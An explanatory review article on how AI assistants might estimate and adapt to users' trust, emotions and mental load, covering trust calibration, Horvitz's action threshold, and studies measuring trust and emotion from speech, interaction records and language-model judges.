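# How AI assistants and their users adapt to each other: trust, emotion and mental load

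## Users as partners whose mental states change

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks through conversation. Most research on assistants is about whether their answers are right. A smaller body of work also covers how much users trust the assistant, how they feel, and how much attention they have to spare. Researchers in this area treat these mental states as changing during a conversation, and they build assistants that estimate and adjust to them.

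Suppose a shopkeeper cut all her prices by 20 percent for a sale and asks an assistant whether raising them by 20 percent will restore them. The correct answer is no. An item that cost 100 now costs 80, and adding 20 percent brings it only to 96, so she needs a rise of 25 percent. Three shopkeepers could respond to this answer differently. One caught the assistant in an arithmetic mistake last week, so she ignores the answer and raises her prices by 20 percent. Another enters 25 at once, as she would have entered any other number. The third asks at the end of a fourteen-hour day, skims four paragraphs of explanation and remembers only the first figure she sees, which is 20.

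An assistant that could tell these people apart might show the distrustful shopkeeper a sum she can check herself, ask the accepting one to test one item before repricing the stock, and send the exhausted one a single line. To do this, it has to estimate each user's state from signs such as a curt reply, an instant acceptance or a run of typing errors, then adapt its presentation. The user's state then changes in response. For example, the distrustful shopkeeper stops checking after a few sums come out right. The estimate of distrust is now out of date and she no longer needs the worked sums, so the assistant has to observe her again.

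Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split this loop into a fast cycle and a slow one. In the fast cycle, the system observes, models the situation, estimates how uncertain its model is, and intervenes. In the slow cycle, it evaluates the outcome, and both the system and the user adapt over days or months. Estimating uncertainty matters because the same behaviour can come from different mental states. In their example, a factory worker no longer glances up when a robot approaches. She may be sensibly used to it or dangerously complacent, and the difference shows only when the robot does something unusual.

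Few existing systems close the loop between person and AI. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 23 were single-shot designs in which neither side adapts. The AI adapted to the person in 8, the person to the AI in 12, and each to the other in 7. Only 11 followed people beyond one episode, and only 10 modelled uncertainty about the human. Moghaddam and Alipour stopped searching when new papers no longer added new categories, so these counts don't give exact shares of the field. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Moghaddam and Alipour attribute this to the loop not being closed, but that is still a conjecture because there are hardly any closed-loop systems to compare.

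### Trust, reliance and mental load

In this field, trust is a user's belief that the assistant will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain. The definition goes back to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), although that paper classes trust as an attitude based on beliefs. Those beliefs can concern what the machine has done so far, how it works, or why somebody built it. Trust based only on past performance tends to be fragile, which fits the shopkeeper who gave up on the assistant after one mistake.

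Reliance is the observable act of following advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse, and give examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

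Lee and See warn against inferring trust directly from reliance, because reliance also depends on other things, such as self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the machine. Another is mental load, which is how much of a person's limited attention and working memory a task takes up. The exhausted shopkeeper may trust the assistant completely and still fail to follow its advice. Somebody else under the same load might accept an answer she half doubts because checking would take ten minutes she does not have. An assistant that recorded the first case as distrust and the second as trust would get both wrong and adapt in the wrong direction.

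### Two kinds of calibration

Trust calibration is the match between how much a user trusts the assistant and how reliable it is. Say an assistant answers 70 of every 100 tax questions correctly. A user who expects 95 correct answers trusts it too much, one who expects 40 trusts it too little, and one who expects about 70 is well calibrated. (An expected score is only a convenient stand-in here, since attitudes do not come in percentages.)

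Confidence calibration is the match between the confidence an AI states and how often it is right. If an assistant marks 100 answers as "90 percent sure" and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated. If 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

An assistant's confidence can be well calibrated when its user's trust is not, and vice versa. If an assistant says it is 60 percent sure of its answers and is right 60 times in 100, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user who takes every answer as certain trusts it too much. If an assistant claims 99 percent confidence in every answer but is right 70 percent of the time, a user who has learned to expect 70 percent has well-calibrated trust despite the assistant's overconfidence. Correcting the assistant's confidence estimates therefore does not by itself correct the user's trust, because the user also has to read the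 estimates and believe them.

A correct average level of trust does not guarantee good decisions either. Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable performance. Suppose a user knows that 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right but cannot tell which ones. If she follows 80 at random, she will on average accept 16 wrong ones and reject 16 right ones, making 32 errors. If she accepts all 100, she will make 20. Matching reliance to average reliability can thus be worse than accepting everything, unless something helps the user see which answers to doubt.

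### Where the idea comes from

The emotional side of the idea comes from Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab, who in 1995 defined affective computing as computing that "relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalled that people in the 1990s found the notion laughable. She reasoned that a machine needs information about when and how to adapt to its user, and that much of it comes from the user's frustration, confusion or interest.

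Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research supplied a way to decide what to do with an uncertain estimate. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. He trained a text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar, and it gave the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then either waited, asked the user, or went ahead. In the simplest case, acting against not acting, the choice depends on two quantities. Let b be the benefit of acting when the user does want help, and c the cost of acting when she does not, each measured against doing nothing. Acting pays when p exceeds a threshold:

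p* = c / (b + c)

With b and c both at 0.5, the program should act whenever p is above 0.5. If the user is deep in other work and an unwanted interruption would be twice as bad for her, c rises to 1 and the threshold to about 0.67. The same evidence about her goal can therefore justify acting at one moment but not at another. For this reason, Horvitz says a system should model the user's attention as well as her goals. His other principles include asking when in doubt, limiting the harm from wrong guesses and letting the user start or stop the service directly.

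Lee and See described trust as a loop. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes reliance, and what the machine then does, as far as its display shows it, feeds back into beliefs. Distrust can therefore preserve itself, because a user who stops consulting an assistant also stops collecting evidence about it and will not notice if it improves.

These strands all concern a person and a machine working on a task. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend and value. They selected 411 papers from an initial 34,213, most of them published between 2019 and January 2024, and criticised a widespread picture of alignment as "static, unidirectional". In that picture, developers collect people's preferences as ratings or rankings and train the model toward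 them, so only the AI adjusts.

The second direction in "bidirectional" alignment is what Shen and colleagues call aligning humans to AI, which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to these systems. This view also treats users' preferences as changeable. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which AI writing help changed how writers saw and approached their work, and therefore what they needed from the next assistant. Suppose the exhausted shopkeeper gets one-line answers for a month and then says she prefers them. The assistant may have found out what suits her, or it may have trained her to expect short answers, and her stated preference would be the same either way. Li and Song's BiCA framework (2025) is an attempt to describe this kind of two-way change mathematically.

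The review also found that much of the research on the second direction, how people adjust to AI, dealt with explaining the system's decisions. Far less covered teaching people general skills for judging AI output, or how long-term use changes behaviour and relationships.

### Partner or tool

How much an assistant should know about its user depends partly on whether one sees it as a tool or a partner. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) start from Steve Jobs's description of computers as "bicycles for the mind" and argue that AI can go beyond tools and become a partner in thought. They want a system that understands the user, that she can understand, and that shares with her an accurate picture of the world. Understanding the user includes knowing her goals, her beliefs, which may be false, and her limits of time, memory and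 attention. They doubt that training ever larger models on human data will reliably produce such a system. They would rather give the machine an explicit model of the person, which it updates by Bayesian inference, shifting belief toward the hypotheses that best explain what she does.

In Collins and colleagues' programming example, a system called WatChat responds when a programmer asks why her code gave a surprising result. It looks for the mistaken idea about the language that would have led her to expect something else, then writes an explanation aimed at that mistake. Another system, CLIPS, infers from a request to prepare the vegetables "while I knead the dough" that the shared goal is pizza. Both systems infer beliefs or goals, for which people's requests provide fairly clear evidence, but neither estimates trust or fatigue. For medicine, Collins and colleagues imagine a partner that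 also reasons about the worries of doctor and patient, but they say that no system yet meets their criteria.

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that even the idea of a partner is too distant, because a partner is still separate from the user. In their view, an assistant that filters what a person reads and frames her options before she starts to deliberate has become a working part of her thinking. They conclude that safety must come from "co-regulation", in which human and AI constrain each other. The person keeps control of goals and value judgements, while the system justifies its claims, signals uncertainty and draws on diverse sources so that she does not hand over her judgement without noticing.

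Gutoreva and colleagues concede that nobody has directly validated the framework, and that constant two-way influence may arise only with sustained use. Validation will be hard with the measurements they suggest. One is the statistical dependence between a person's decisions and the AI's over repeated use, but a user who copies every answer, the case they most want to prevent, would score very high. The other is how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, but a stubborn user who rejects good advice would diverge too. Either measure would need a record of whether the user or the AI was right.

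They also respond to the view that well-chosen levels of automation and calibrated trust are enough to keep a human supervisor in charge. They argue that AI agents now work through long chains of steps and disrupt supervision before the human can recover it. This is a fair point about supervising individual steps, but it does not support their stronger claim that constraining the AI from outside cannot achieve safety, because a developer can limit what an agent may do and still design for the user's side of the interaction.

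The opposing view is that an assistant should remain a tool and infer as little about its user as it can. The dispute is older than language models. Horvitz took a position between researchers building agents that sense what a user is doing and act for her, and those who preferred interfaces that she operates directly. Picard herself allowed, in *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999), that some machines are useful "as rigid tools" and can stay that way. One argument for tools is that they are predictable. A user calibrates her trust by watching what a system does, and a system that keeps changing its manner to suit her is harder to learn. Collins and colleagues also note that calling a system a "tool" makes it seem less human, and they worry about users who credit machines with intentions.

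A more serious concern is that models of people can be misused. Collins and colleagues call such models dual-use because anyone who can infer what a user thinks in order to help her can also mislead, surveil or manipulate her. Moghaddam and Alipour list surveillance and manipulation among the risks of adaptive systems, along with over-reliance and loss of skill. They deliberately leave cameras out of the factory they describe because visitors who cross the floor have not consented. An estimate that the shopkeeper is exhausted and accepts whatever she reads would help a seller at least as much as it would help an assistant protect her.

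Defenders of adaptation can answer that a tool which treats everyone alike still makes assumptions about its users. Four paragraphs of explanation suit a rested reader but burden the exhausted shopkeeper. Horvitz's threshold helps show where the two sides disagree. If the user can easily say "short answers, please", then guessing her state gains little over asking. With the gain from a correct guess, b, at 0.05 and the loss from a wrong one, c, at 1, the assistant should act on its guess only when it is more than 95 percent sure. If holding the estimate harms her even when it is correct, b can fall below zero, and then the assistant should not act on it however accurate it is. The partner view therefore depends on there being states that users cannot or will not report, estimates accurate enough to meet the threshold, and some assurance about who else can use those estimates.

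LookOut had a manual setting that partly fit the tool view, since the program did nothing until the user clicked its icon. She could also have it show a small red check mark whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. This avoided interrupting her, but the classifier still had to analyze her mail and infer what she wanted in order to show the mark.

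## Estimating trust from conversation and behaviour

Researchers usually measure how much people trust an assistant by asking them. A common questionnaire for automated systems (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) has people rate twelve statements, such as "the system is suspicious", from 1 to 7. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and Golino, 2025) introduced the Trust-In-LLMs Index, a questionnaire about trust in language models that covers both reasoned and emotional trust.

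Questionnaires suit the end of an experiment better than the middle of a conversation. To track the distrustful shopkeeper's trust by survey, an assistant would have to interrupt her after every sum. Li, Alsaid and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust*, list this interruption first among the faults of surveys. They add that the wording can shape the reply. Someone who reads that the system is "suspicious" may start to see it that way, even if she hadn't thought so before.

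An assistant could estimate trust from a user's word choice or tone of voice, or from its past advice and how that advice turned out. Heart rate and skin conductance are also somewhat informative, but measuring them well often requires electrodes, which few people will wear for routine questions, such as asking about prices.

### Words and tone of voice

In a 2020 paper, Li and colleagues proposed replacing the trust questionnaire with a conversation. The assistant first asks a broad question about the user's experience. If she says she doesn't really like it, the assistant asks why, and only then moves on to a topic such as the system's performance. To keep loaded words out of the questions, the researchers take the items in existing trust scales, group words of similar meaning by computer, and pick a general term for each group. They covered only how to write the questions and left scoring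 the answers to later work. They also warned that the method does not suit people who are under heavy load or short of time.

The scoring came from an experiment in Li's (2023) doctoral dissertation under John Lee, *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*. NASA's plan for long missions motivated the experiment, because delays in communication with the ground will make crews depend more on software aboard. Twenty-four participants ran the carbon dioxide removal system of a simulated space station with help from a voice assistant named Bucky. At one level of reliability all of Bucky's recommendations were correct, and at the other only 20 percent were. Each participant completed two cycles at each level, and each cycle had three events (startup, venting and shutdown), for twelve events in all. After every event Bucky asked six open questions, such as how the participant would describe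 its performance. The participant then filled in the twelve-item questionnaire, and the computer models had to predict the score. Average trust was 5.78 out of 7 with the reliable Bucky and 4.37 with the unreliable one.

Participants therefore still had to stop work for both the questions and the survey. The experiment tested whether speech carries information about trust, a precondition for an assistant to estimate trust from speech without the user noticing.

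Li extracted 20 features from the recordings and their transcripts. The text features included the length of an answer and its sentiment (how positive or negative the words are). The voice features included pitch and formants, the frequencies where a voice concentrates its energy. She trained eight types of model on the text features, the voice features and both together, and tested them only on people whose data she hadn't used in training.

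The best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Accuracy was measured by adjusted R², the share of the variation in trust ratings that a model explains, with a deduction for the number of features it uses. The random forest scored 0.34 with text alone, 0.32 with voice alone, and 0.71 with both. Other types of model did slightly better on a single source, reaching 0.37 for text and 0.41 for voice. Removing the voice therefore roughly halves the variation explained. It also raises the typical error from 0.56 to 0.78 standard deviations, where guessing the average every time would give about 1.

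The most important feature was sentiment adjusted for context, so that "I am not happy" counts as negative. It was followed by formants (the resonant frequencies of the voice), a set of sound-spectrum measures also used in speech recognition, and variation in pitch. Participants who trusted Bucky more used more positive words and had higher first and second formants. Li offers several explanations for the higher formants, but the experiment does not show which is right: positive and excited emotions raise them, smiling while speaking raises them, and people may choose words with different vowels when they trust the listener.

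Most people type to language-model assistants, so the text-only result is the relevant one, and even 0.34 may be too optimistic. Li dropped every utterance that contained no word from her sentiment dictionaries, along with answers that only named a procedure. This left 810 utterances, fewer than half of the 1,806 recordings. These rules would have excluded a typical message to an assistant, such as "now do the same for the winter stock". The utterances she kept were also replies to questions about the assistant, whereas people in the middle of a task rarely comment on the assistant. Typing does avoid the errors of speech recognition, which was only about 70 percent accurate in the experiment.

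It is also unclear how much of the signal was trust. An assistant that is wrong four times out of five is annoying, and a model could score well by detecting annoyance. *A Study on the Manifestation of Trust in Speech* (Gauder, Pepino and colleagues, 2021) has the same problem. The researchers told 84 Spanish speakers that earlier users had rated an assistant at either 4.9 or 1.4 stars out of 5. The highly rated assistant made no mistakes, and the other gave wrong answers to half of the difficult questions. A program using features of the speaker's voice could identify which assistant the speaker was talking to with up to 76 percent accuracy, where chance would give 50. The features came from research showing that people tend to speak slowly to infants and foreigners, with more pauses and exaggerated vowels. The program detected the kind of assistant, which Gauder and colleagues call a proxy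 for trust. They also had expert listeners rate the speakers' trust, but the experts agreed very little with one another, so human judgement of a voice is a poor standard for checking a program's.

### The record of right and wrong advice

An assistant that cannot hear its user may still have a record of how its advice turned out. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested how far such records can replace a trust survey. Participants in its studies each worked through 30 problems. On each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the assistant's answer and stated confidence, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the assistant as a whole number from 0 to 10.

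Srinivasan and Thomason tried five estimators. They fitted these to 1,350 interactions and tested them on another 900, from different sessions. Their smoothing formula shows how such an estimator works:

τ_t = r(2a_t − 1) + (1 − r)τ_{t−1}

Here τ_t is estimated trust after problem t, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it starts at 0. The term a_t is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the bracket 2a_t − 1 is either +1 or −1. The parameter r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts against everything before it. Take r = 0.3 as an illustration, with two correct answers and then an error:

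- After the first correct answer: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30
- After the second: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.51
- After the error: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.057

The error removes almost all the trust that two correct answers had built. If it had come first, trust would have ended at 0.363, because the formula gives older results less weight. A variant multiplies each result by the assistant's stated confidence, so a confident mistake lowers trust more than a hesitant one.

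The other three estimators were the assistant's accuracy over the last five problems, the gap between the assistant's accuracy and the user's, and a linear regression trained to predict how trust changes after each problem. The results on the 900 test interactions were as follows.

| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
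| Assistant's accuracy minus the user's | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Smoothed results | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| Smoothed results weighted by confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| Linear regression | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that estimated and reported trust rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation. The best correlation, 0.509 from the regression, means that the estimates account for only about a quarter (0.26) of the variation in reported trust. This is far below the 0.71 that Li obtained from text and voice, but the two tasks differ. Large swings in reliability make trust easier to predict, and Bucky was either always right or usually wrong, while the simulated assistants in Srinivasan and Thomason's main experiments were right 64 or 71 percent of the time.

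The F1 score measures how well an estimator picks out particular moments, here those when trust is very low or very high. It combines precision, the share of flagged moments that really are low-trust, with recall, the share of low-trust moments that the estimator flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user's trust is low at 20 of 100 moments, and an estimator flags 25 moments, 10 of them correctly. Precision is 10/25 = 0.40, recall is 10/20 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.44. An estimator that flagged all 100 moments would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.20 and its F1 0.33. A high F1 therefore requires both few false alarms and few misses.

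No estimator scored above 0.5 for either kind of moment. An estimator would score 0.5, for example, if it missed half of the low-trust moments and half of its flags were wrong. By Horvitz's threshold, acting on a flag that is right half the time is worthwhile only if helping a distrustful user does at least as much good as a mistaken intervention does harm. Srinivasan and Thomason used participants' self-reported trust in their own experiments on adapting advice.

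The table also shows that the estimator with the lowest correlation, the gap between the assistant's accuracy and the user's, was slightly better than the others at detecting low trust. Perhaps people lose trust in an assistant mainly when they see themselves doing better without it. Developers who want to know when to intervene should not choose an estimator by its correlation alone.

A more basic weakness is that the smoothing formula contains nothing about the individual user. Two people who saw the same run of right and wrong answers get the same estimate, even though, as Li discusses, some people come to trust a system that others distrust. Adding whether each user followed the advice would help tell them apart. Srinivasan and Thomason found that people who reported more trust were more likely to switch to the assistant's answer on the next problem, but they could see a switch only because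 participants had to commit to an answer first. Without that first answer, an observer can't tell whether the shopkeeper who enters 25 percent took the assistant's word for it or worked the figure out herself and asked for confirmation.

The formula also assumes that the user finds out whether the advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed questions with language-model advisers, some prompted to be always accurate and others never. Participants relied more on advisers that had been helpful before, but only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the behaviour of people with accurate and inaccurate advisers did not show the large difference in trust that a formula based on the adviser's accuracy would have predicted.

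Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that real assistants rarely get this feedback either. Computing a_t requires knowing whether the assistant's last answer was right, and an assistant that could detect a wrong answer at the time could have given a better one. Sometimes the evidence arrives later, as when code fails to run or a customer complains about a price. Even then, the assistant and the user may find out about the mistake at different times, and only what the user knows affects her trust.

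### Asking a language model to judge

Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training or prompting language models to estimate trust from the conversation itself. Such a model could use remarks that Li's sentiment dictionaries miss, such as "I'll run this past my accountant", which has no emotional words but may well be a sign of doubt.

*VizTrust* (Wang, Tulk Jesso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that estimates users' trust from their conversations, for use by chatbot designers. After each message from the user, language-model agents rate four dimensions of trust from 1 to 7: how competent, honest, well-meaning and predictable the user thinks the chatbot is. Each agent checks for particular signs. For instance, accepting advice and asking follow-up questions count toward the competence rating, and sharing feelings counts toward the rating for being well-meaning. In the paper's example, a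 software engineer under stress talks to a therapy chatbot that keeps recommending meditation and time-management apps. The competence rating drops sharply between his third and fifth messages, and all four ratings are low by the seventh.

The ratings follow the story well, but some of the reasoning behind them is doubtful. The honesty agent gave a 3 partly because it treated the user's question about how meditation could help with stress as a demand for verification. The competence agent's instructions count follow-up questions as a sign of trust, so the same message could lower one rating and raise another. The honesty agent also counted the user's tolerance of the chatbot's limits as evidence of low trust. Only the user could have said which interpretation was right, and Wang and colleagues did not compare the ratings with any user's own report.

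In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and three other models a series of invented dialogues between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. GPT-4o followed the main changes in the relationship, including the damage when the student missed a second deadline without asking for help, but it also attributed to the professor a request he had not made. The researchers judged the answers by reading them. Because the characters are fictional, there was no actual trust to compare the analysis with.

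*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which language models classified Reddit posts about generative AI. Five people labelled each post in a sample as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. The best model, GPT-5.1, reached an overall F1 of 0.80 against the majority label. It scored 0.89 for distrust and 0.84 for trust, but only 0.60 for posts that expressed neither and 0.24 for posts that expressed both, of which it found only 15 percent.

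These scores are much higher than those in the table above, but the task was easier. The labels record what readers saw in a post, and nobody asked the writers what they felt. Even the readers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Pessianzadeh and colleagues discarded posts on which fewer than three of the five readers chose the same label, which removed the hardest cases from the test. People who post about AI on Reddit are also giving an opinion of it, whereas most of what they type to an assistant is about something else. An assistant would therefore receive far more neutral and mixed messages, on which the model did worst, than open praise or complaint.

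Models newer than GPT-5.1 may read such messages better. To show that they estimate trust, researchers would still have to compare the models' ratings with what users report during the same conversation, as Li did for speech and Srinivasan and Thomason did for interaction records.

### Trust in one assistant and trust in general

The estimates so far concern momentary trust in a particular assistant. People also differ in how much they trust others in general, and their language can reflect that too. For *Quantifying generalized trust in individuals and counties using language*, Giorgi, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the Facebook posts of 19,445 users who had rated three statements, such as "I trust what people say". They tested it on 438 others who had answered a ten-item version of the questionnaire.

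The model's estimates correlated with the questionnaire at 0.49 after Giorgi and colleagues corrected for measurement error. The uncorrected correlation was lower. More trusting people wrote about travel, social events and things they looked forward to, and congratulated others more. Less trusting people swore more and expressed more anger. They also used the words "people" and "they" more often, typically in negative remarks about others in general.

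This estimate is not interchangeable with that of Srinivasan and Thomason's regression, though the figures, 0.49 and 0.509, are close. Giorgi and colleagues measured a fairly stable trait using everything a person had posted, often over many months. When they divided the posts into half-year periods, scores from different periods correlated at between 0.57 and 0.74. Such an estimate would hardly change when the shopkeeper catches the assistant in a mistake, whereas an estimate of momentary trust should fall. It also concerns trust in people, and somebody who complains online that everybody lies may confide in an assistant for that very reason.

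General disposition has also been a weak predictor of how people treat a particular system. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which people's propensity to trust did not predict their reliance on AI advice. Li analysed why people's trust in the same automation diverges and found that adding measures of this propensity and of complacency raised the variation explained from 40 to 41 percent.

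Disposition might be more useful at the start, before there is any history. De Duro and colleagues found that trust in language models was higher among extraverts and people open to new experience, and lower among people prone to anxiety and other negative emotions. The smoothing formula starts everybody at 0, but a developer could start a trusting person higher. The effect would fade quickly, because with r = 0.3 each new result multiplies the weight of the starting value by 0.7, leaving less than 3 percent of it after ten answers.

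## Estimating emotion and mental load from text

Most datasets for training models to recognise emotion in text, like the labelled Reddit posts about AI, record the emotions readers perceived rather than those the writers felt. A model that does well on such data has learned to predict readers' labels, but only the writers can confirm whether its predictions match what they felt.

### What writers report and what readers see

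For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts that 123 American social media users had written within the past year. Each writer marked all the emotions a post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled the same post. Three matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. The table compares each group's majority labels with the writer's. Its figures are averages over the emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

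| Who labelled the post | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Readers like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Readers unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models did better than either group of readers, mainly because they identified more of the emotions that authors had marked. But they labeled only 0.1 percent of posts neutral, compared with 6.3 percent for authors. An assistant that overdetects emotion in this way would console people who are just asking a question.

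Merging the 28 categories into seven broad ones raised every score, so some of the errors were confusions between similar emotions such as joy and admiration. But the models' F1 was still only 0.54, which means many labels were in the wrong broad category too.

Raw agreement would make these labels look better than they are, because most emotions are absent from most posts. Suppose a writer marks anger in 10 of 100 posts. A reader who never marks anger agrees with her about the other 90, which is 90 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

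κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if both people kept their overall rates of marking anger but picked the posts at random. For the reader who never marks anger, p_e is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0. A second reader marks 10 posts, 4 of which the writer also marked. The two also agree on the 84 posts that neither marked, so p_o is 0.88. With p_e at 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, kappa is 0.33. The second reader has lower raw agreement than the first but a higher kappa.

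In the study by Li and colleagues, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. It was relatively high for anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realization, relief and approval. Posts that expressed a feeling outright, with "happy" or "thank you", were easy to label. Others gave readers few clues, such as a two-sentence introduction of a pet dove that its writer labeled as love, excitement and optimism. Some writers chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language.

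The study is a limited test of reading emotion from text. Only 44 percent of the posts had no images. The posts' writers also labeled what each post expressed, sometimes months after writing it, and this may differ from what they felt at the time. Li and colleagues could not reconcile 9.2 percent of these labels with the posts, but kept them because an outsider cannot verify what somebody felt. If some of those labels were careless, the scores somewhat understate the true match.

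The gap also appears in customer service, which is closer to what assistants do. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person secretly plays the part of the machine. Agreement between participants' own emotion labels and those of outside annotators averaged 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Models trained on observers' labels

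El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how well models trained on observers' ratings of emotion predict people's ratings of their own emotions. The training data were podcast clips that observers had rated on two scales, from negative to positive and from calm to excited. Some models used the voice and others the transcript. The researchers then tested the models on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions straight afterwards.

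The match between ratings was measured with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one set is consistently too high or too low. On the negative–positive scale, the best text model scored 0.64 against observers' ratings of the monologues but only about 0.31 against the speakers' own. On the calm–excited scale, the same model scored 0.05 against the speakers' ratings. Sound did not help, as the voice model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings but 0.03 against speakers'.

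Human observers did no better. Agreement between their average rating of a monologue and the speaker's own rating was 0.35 on the negative–positive scale and −0.18 on the calm–excited scale. The weakness therefore comes partly from what people show, and a better model trained on the same kind of labels would not remove it.

Results were much better when the subject mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, grade each monologue from 1 to 5 for personal significance. The same model's negative–positive estimates matched the speakers' at 0.8 for grade 5 and 0.49 for grade 4, but at close to zero for grades 1 and 2. The grades need more checking, because the researchers reviewed only a tenth of them, and only for obvious errors. If the pattern holds, an assistant could judge a shopkeeper's mood far better when she describes her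 divorce than when she makes a typical work request, such as asking for new prices on the winter stock.

### Emotion during a conversation

For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), eleven American adults labelled their own emotions during 200 conversations with language models. The topics were randomly assigned and included debt, siblings and breakups. When participants' mood shifted, they could tag the turn with one of 20 words from PANAS, a standard mood questionnaire, and rate the emotion's strength from 1 to 7.

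In the same session, participants reviewed every turn, corrected the tags and compared three replies: the one they had received, one the model wrote after learning what they would have preferred, and one they wrote themselves. Eleven models then predicted each participant's tags and ranking of the three replies at every turn, without seeing later turns.

The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than those Li and colleagues tested, though developers have since released stronger ones. The tested models' F1 for the emotion tags ranged from 0.106 to 0.141. The task was harder than Li and colleagues', so these scores don't mean that models got worse after 2024. Participants tagged only the shifts they noticed and chose to report. The list of emotions also separates "scared" from "afraid" but has no word for sad or happy, so a sad participant had to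 choose something like "upset". When Lubrano and colleagues gave partial credit for choosing a similar emotion, the models scored between 0.227 and 0.278.

Three people who tried the same task on seven of the conversations had F1 scores of 0.168 to 0.192, higher than any model's average over all 200, but seven conversations are too few for a firm comparison. In one conversation, one of the three happened to be predicting his own answers from weeks earlier. He matched his earlier preferences between replies only 60 percent of the time, slightly less often than he matched other people's. A single case proves little, but it illustrates that self-reports vary too, so no estimate can match them perfectly.

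The models were also less accurate for participants with a mental health diagnosis. With partial credit, they averaged 0.202 for the five participants with a diagnosis and 0.310 for the six without one, and all eleven models showed this gap. They also did worse in conversations that left the participant in a more negative mood (0.195) than in those that left her in a more positive one (0.287). With so few participants, the gap between the two groups may come from the habits of the five people with a diagnosis. If it holds more widely, the estimates are least accurate for some of the people an assistant would most need to notice.

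Background information about the person did little to improve the models' estimates in either study. Li and colleagues told the models each writer's age, gender and race, and the median F1 stayed at 0.4. Lubrano and colleagues gave the models a participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation, and the overall scores of most models did not improve.

Models that identified emotion well were not reliably good at predicting which reply people preferred or at writing replies themselves. Across the 2,200 combinations of model and conversation, the correlation between F1 for emotion and accuracy in predicting the preferred reply was 0.03. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest partial-credit score for emotion, but it picked the preferred reply of a pair only 50.3 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 was middling at identifying emotion but best at predicting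 preferences, with 64.6 percent accuracy. Another language model graded replies that the models wrote, and those grades correlated with F1 for emotion at only 0.09.

These low correlations have two possible explanations. One is that a model can recognize that someone is upset without knowing what she wants. A shopkeeper upset about a lost delivery may want sympathy or the supplier's phone number. The other is that the emotion scores, which were low and almost the same for every model, may be mostly noise, in which case they would not correlate with anything. *AttuneBench* shows that a developer cannot pick a model by its emotion score and expect better replies, but it does not show that reading emotion well would be useless.

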